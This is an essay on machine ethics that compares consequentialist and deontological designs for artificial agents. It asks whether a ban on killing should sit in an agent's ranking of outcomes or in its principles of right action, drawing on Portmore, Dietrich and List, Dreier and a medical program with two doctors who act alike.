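Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, had already criticised an earlier proposal of Portmore's, on which the reference of "good" depends on the speaker, like that of "here". Franz and Hans could then both truthfully say, "It is always permissible for me to bring about the most good." But the compelling idea was that it is always permissible for *everyone* to do so. Suppose Hans could commit one murder to prevent murders by Franz and Jens. Franz thinks that Hans ought to refrain, even though Franz's own ranking makes it better for Hans to commit the murder. Franz therefore has to say that Hans is sometimes forbidden to bring about the most good. Similar reasoning applies to any other speaker, so the general claim is false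 whoever makes it.

Portmore's defence is that one outcome outranks another for an agent if that agent ought to prefer it. People have views about what an agent ought to prefer before they have any moral theory, and these views aren't just restatements of their verdicts about actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people. He ought to save the larger group, but a parent whose child is in the smaller one ought to prefer that he save that group. Likewise, Franz ought to prefer that he not commit a murder, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions. Cullity gives a similar account, on which something is good relative to a person if it is fitting for that person to favour it. For example, it is fitting for a father to celebrate his daughter's new job more than the equally good job of a stranger's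 son.

This is a good answer to the charge that the phrase has no independent meaning, but it makes matching every verdict harder. Suppose a mother ought to hand her daughter over to the police, but ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. A defender of the preference account has to give up one of these judgements. A designer who works backwards from the verdicts can avoid the conflict by ranking the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives, but then the ranking has no meaning independent of the verdicts.

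The philosopher Christopher Howard raises a different objection. If the mafia will kill five people unless you kill a sixth, your reason to refuse seems to be the value of that sixth person, whereas a preference for not killing anyone yourself seems self-indulgent. The encyclopedia replies that the victim's value can explain why you ought to have that preference.

A variable's name doesn't change how a program runs, so the designer's reason for counting the agent's own killings as −100 is more informative than what the designer calls the number. The number may belong to a theory of the good if the reason is that an agent has a special responsibility for what it does. If the designer chose −100 only because at −50 the agent would kill to prevent 60 killings, the number is a prohibition written as a value.

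### Which properties matter and how they matter

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, describe moral theories without requiring a ranking of outcomes. Their description specifies which properties of the options matter in a given situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is right if its relevant properties outweigh, or at least tie with, those of every alternative.

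An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows why a ranking can be too restrictive. A polite guest doesn't take the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small pieces are left, she has to take the small one. No ranking of the pieces fits both cases, because the medium piece would have to tie with the small one in the first and rank below it in the second. But both verdicts follow if the relevant property is being the biggest piece on offer, and lacking it is better than having it.

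(One could rescue the ranking by treating "the medium piece when there is a bigger one" and "the medium piece when there isn't" as different options. But if a designer does this for every situation, no option ever occurs twice, and the ranking is just a list of the verdicts.)

They also analyse Bernard Williams's case in which an army captain is about to kill ten people but will spare nine of them if Jim, who is passing by, kills one. A consequentialist theory might count only one kind of property, the number of deaths, and require Jim to kill. A deontological theory could rank numbers of deaths in the same way but add the property "the chooser kills someone" and place every option that has it below every option that doesn't, so Jim has to refuse. This theory doesn't need a −100 or a separate ranking for Jim. When the captain is choosing, killing the ten also has the added property, so the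 theory forbids it.

Dietrich and List's two parameters differ from the good and the right. Their list of what matters includes both the number of deaths and "the chooser kills someone", which a deontologist would treat as part of the theory of the right. Their scheme is closer to the division in Robin Hood's program, where labels such as "moral" and "desired" are the properties that matter and the ranked principles determine how they matter.

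We can't always infer even these parameters from verdicts. Ethical egoism, for example, is the view that each person should pursue his or her own welfare, and it can be described in two ways that give identical verdicts. On one description, a different property matters for each agent (Franz's welfare for Franz, Hans's for Hans). On the other, the same property, "the agent's own welfare", matters for everyone. Dietrich and List compare this to science, where rival theories can fit all the same observations. Conduct can still rule some theories out. Anyone who watched the polite guest for long enough could conclude that she isn't just following a fixed ranking of pieces of cake.

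### Two doctors who act alike

Two doctors in the medical program of Berreby and colleagues have different goods and principles but the same conduct. One values helpfulness and follows the principle of the least bad consequence, while the other values the right to life and follows act utilitarianism. According to the published verdicts, treatment Alpha is the only one either doctor is permitted to give.

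Trying other treatments of this kind on 100 patients wouldn't reveal a difference between the doctors. As long as every treatment kills somebody and the program counts each treatment's deaths as a single event, both doctors choose the treatment with the fewest deaths, because the number of cures doesn't affect the first doctor's worst consequence or the second doctor's total.

Replacing the theory of the good in both doctors can separate them. The table shows which treatment each principle permits when both doctors have the same values:

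| Theory of the good in both doctors | Least bad consequence | Act utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Alpha | Gamma |
| Right to life | Alpha | Alpha |

If both agents value helpfulness, they disagree, so their principles must have been different all along. They still agree if both value the right to life instead, so someone who tested them only with that value might wrongly conclude that their principles were the same.

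The same test distinguishes the −100 agent from a deontologist with a threshold of 100. If both are given a theory of the good that counts every killing as −1, whoever commits it, the deontologist still won't kill one person to prevent two killings, because the ban is in its theory of the right. The −100 agent compares −1 with −2 and kills the one person.

Running this test requires replacing a part of the agent. An observer who sees only the agent's conduct can't do that, nor can an engineer whose agent learned its values and rules from a single reward that combined them.

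### An engineering choice or a claim about morality

Dreier thinks that two theories that agree on every verdict in every possible world are the same theory in different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If he is right, a designer can put a prohibition wherever it is most convenient, which is sometimes in the ranking of outcomes. The philosopher Seth Lazar restates his own deontological theory as a ranking of outcomes so that he can use decision theory to apply it when information is incomplete. He calls his interest in the restatement "purely instrumental".

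An example of Frank Jackson's counts against Dreier's view. If a man raises both arms, the result will be wonderful. If he raises only the left, it will be dreadful, and if he raises neither, it will be acceptable. He can raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left he won't in fact raise the right. Some philosophers conclude that he shouldn't raise his left arm, because the result would be dreadful. Others conclude that he should, because raising it is part of the best thing he can do. Both groups rank the outcomes the same way but disagree about what he ought to do, so "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" don't seem to refer to the same thing.

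Many philosophers also think that a moral theory should explain what makes acts right, and that theories with the same verdicts can differ about this. The encyclopedia compares a utilitarian with a believer who holds that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills us to maximise happiness. The two agree about every act. But if the believer became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, he would have to accept that doing so was right, while the utilitarian's view would stay the same. This applies the test on the two doctors to people, by changing one belief and seeing which verdicts change with it.

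The comparison with temperature fails for programs, even if Dreier is right about morality. Changing the unit never affects how hot the water is, but two programs that behave identically can behave differently after the same edit. A hospital that expects to revise its agent's values, but never wants those revisions to weaken the ban on killing, has a good reason to put the ban in the theory of the right, even if it hasn't settled what makes killing wrong.

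When an agent has to justify what it does, the division between its theory of the good and its theory of the right becomes a claim about morality. "I must not kill you" and "outcomes in which I kill you rank very low for me" support the same restraint but give different reasons for it. If a designer chose the ranking only for convenience, the agent could always do the right thing and still give the wrong reason. Even perfect agreement with people's verdicts wouldn't show that its reason was right, because a program that put the ban in its theory of the right could agree with them just as well.
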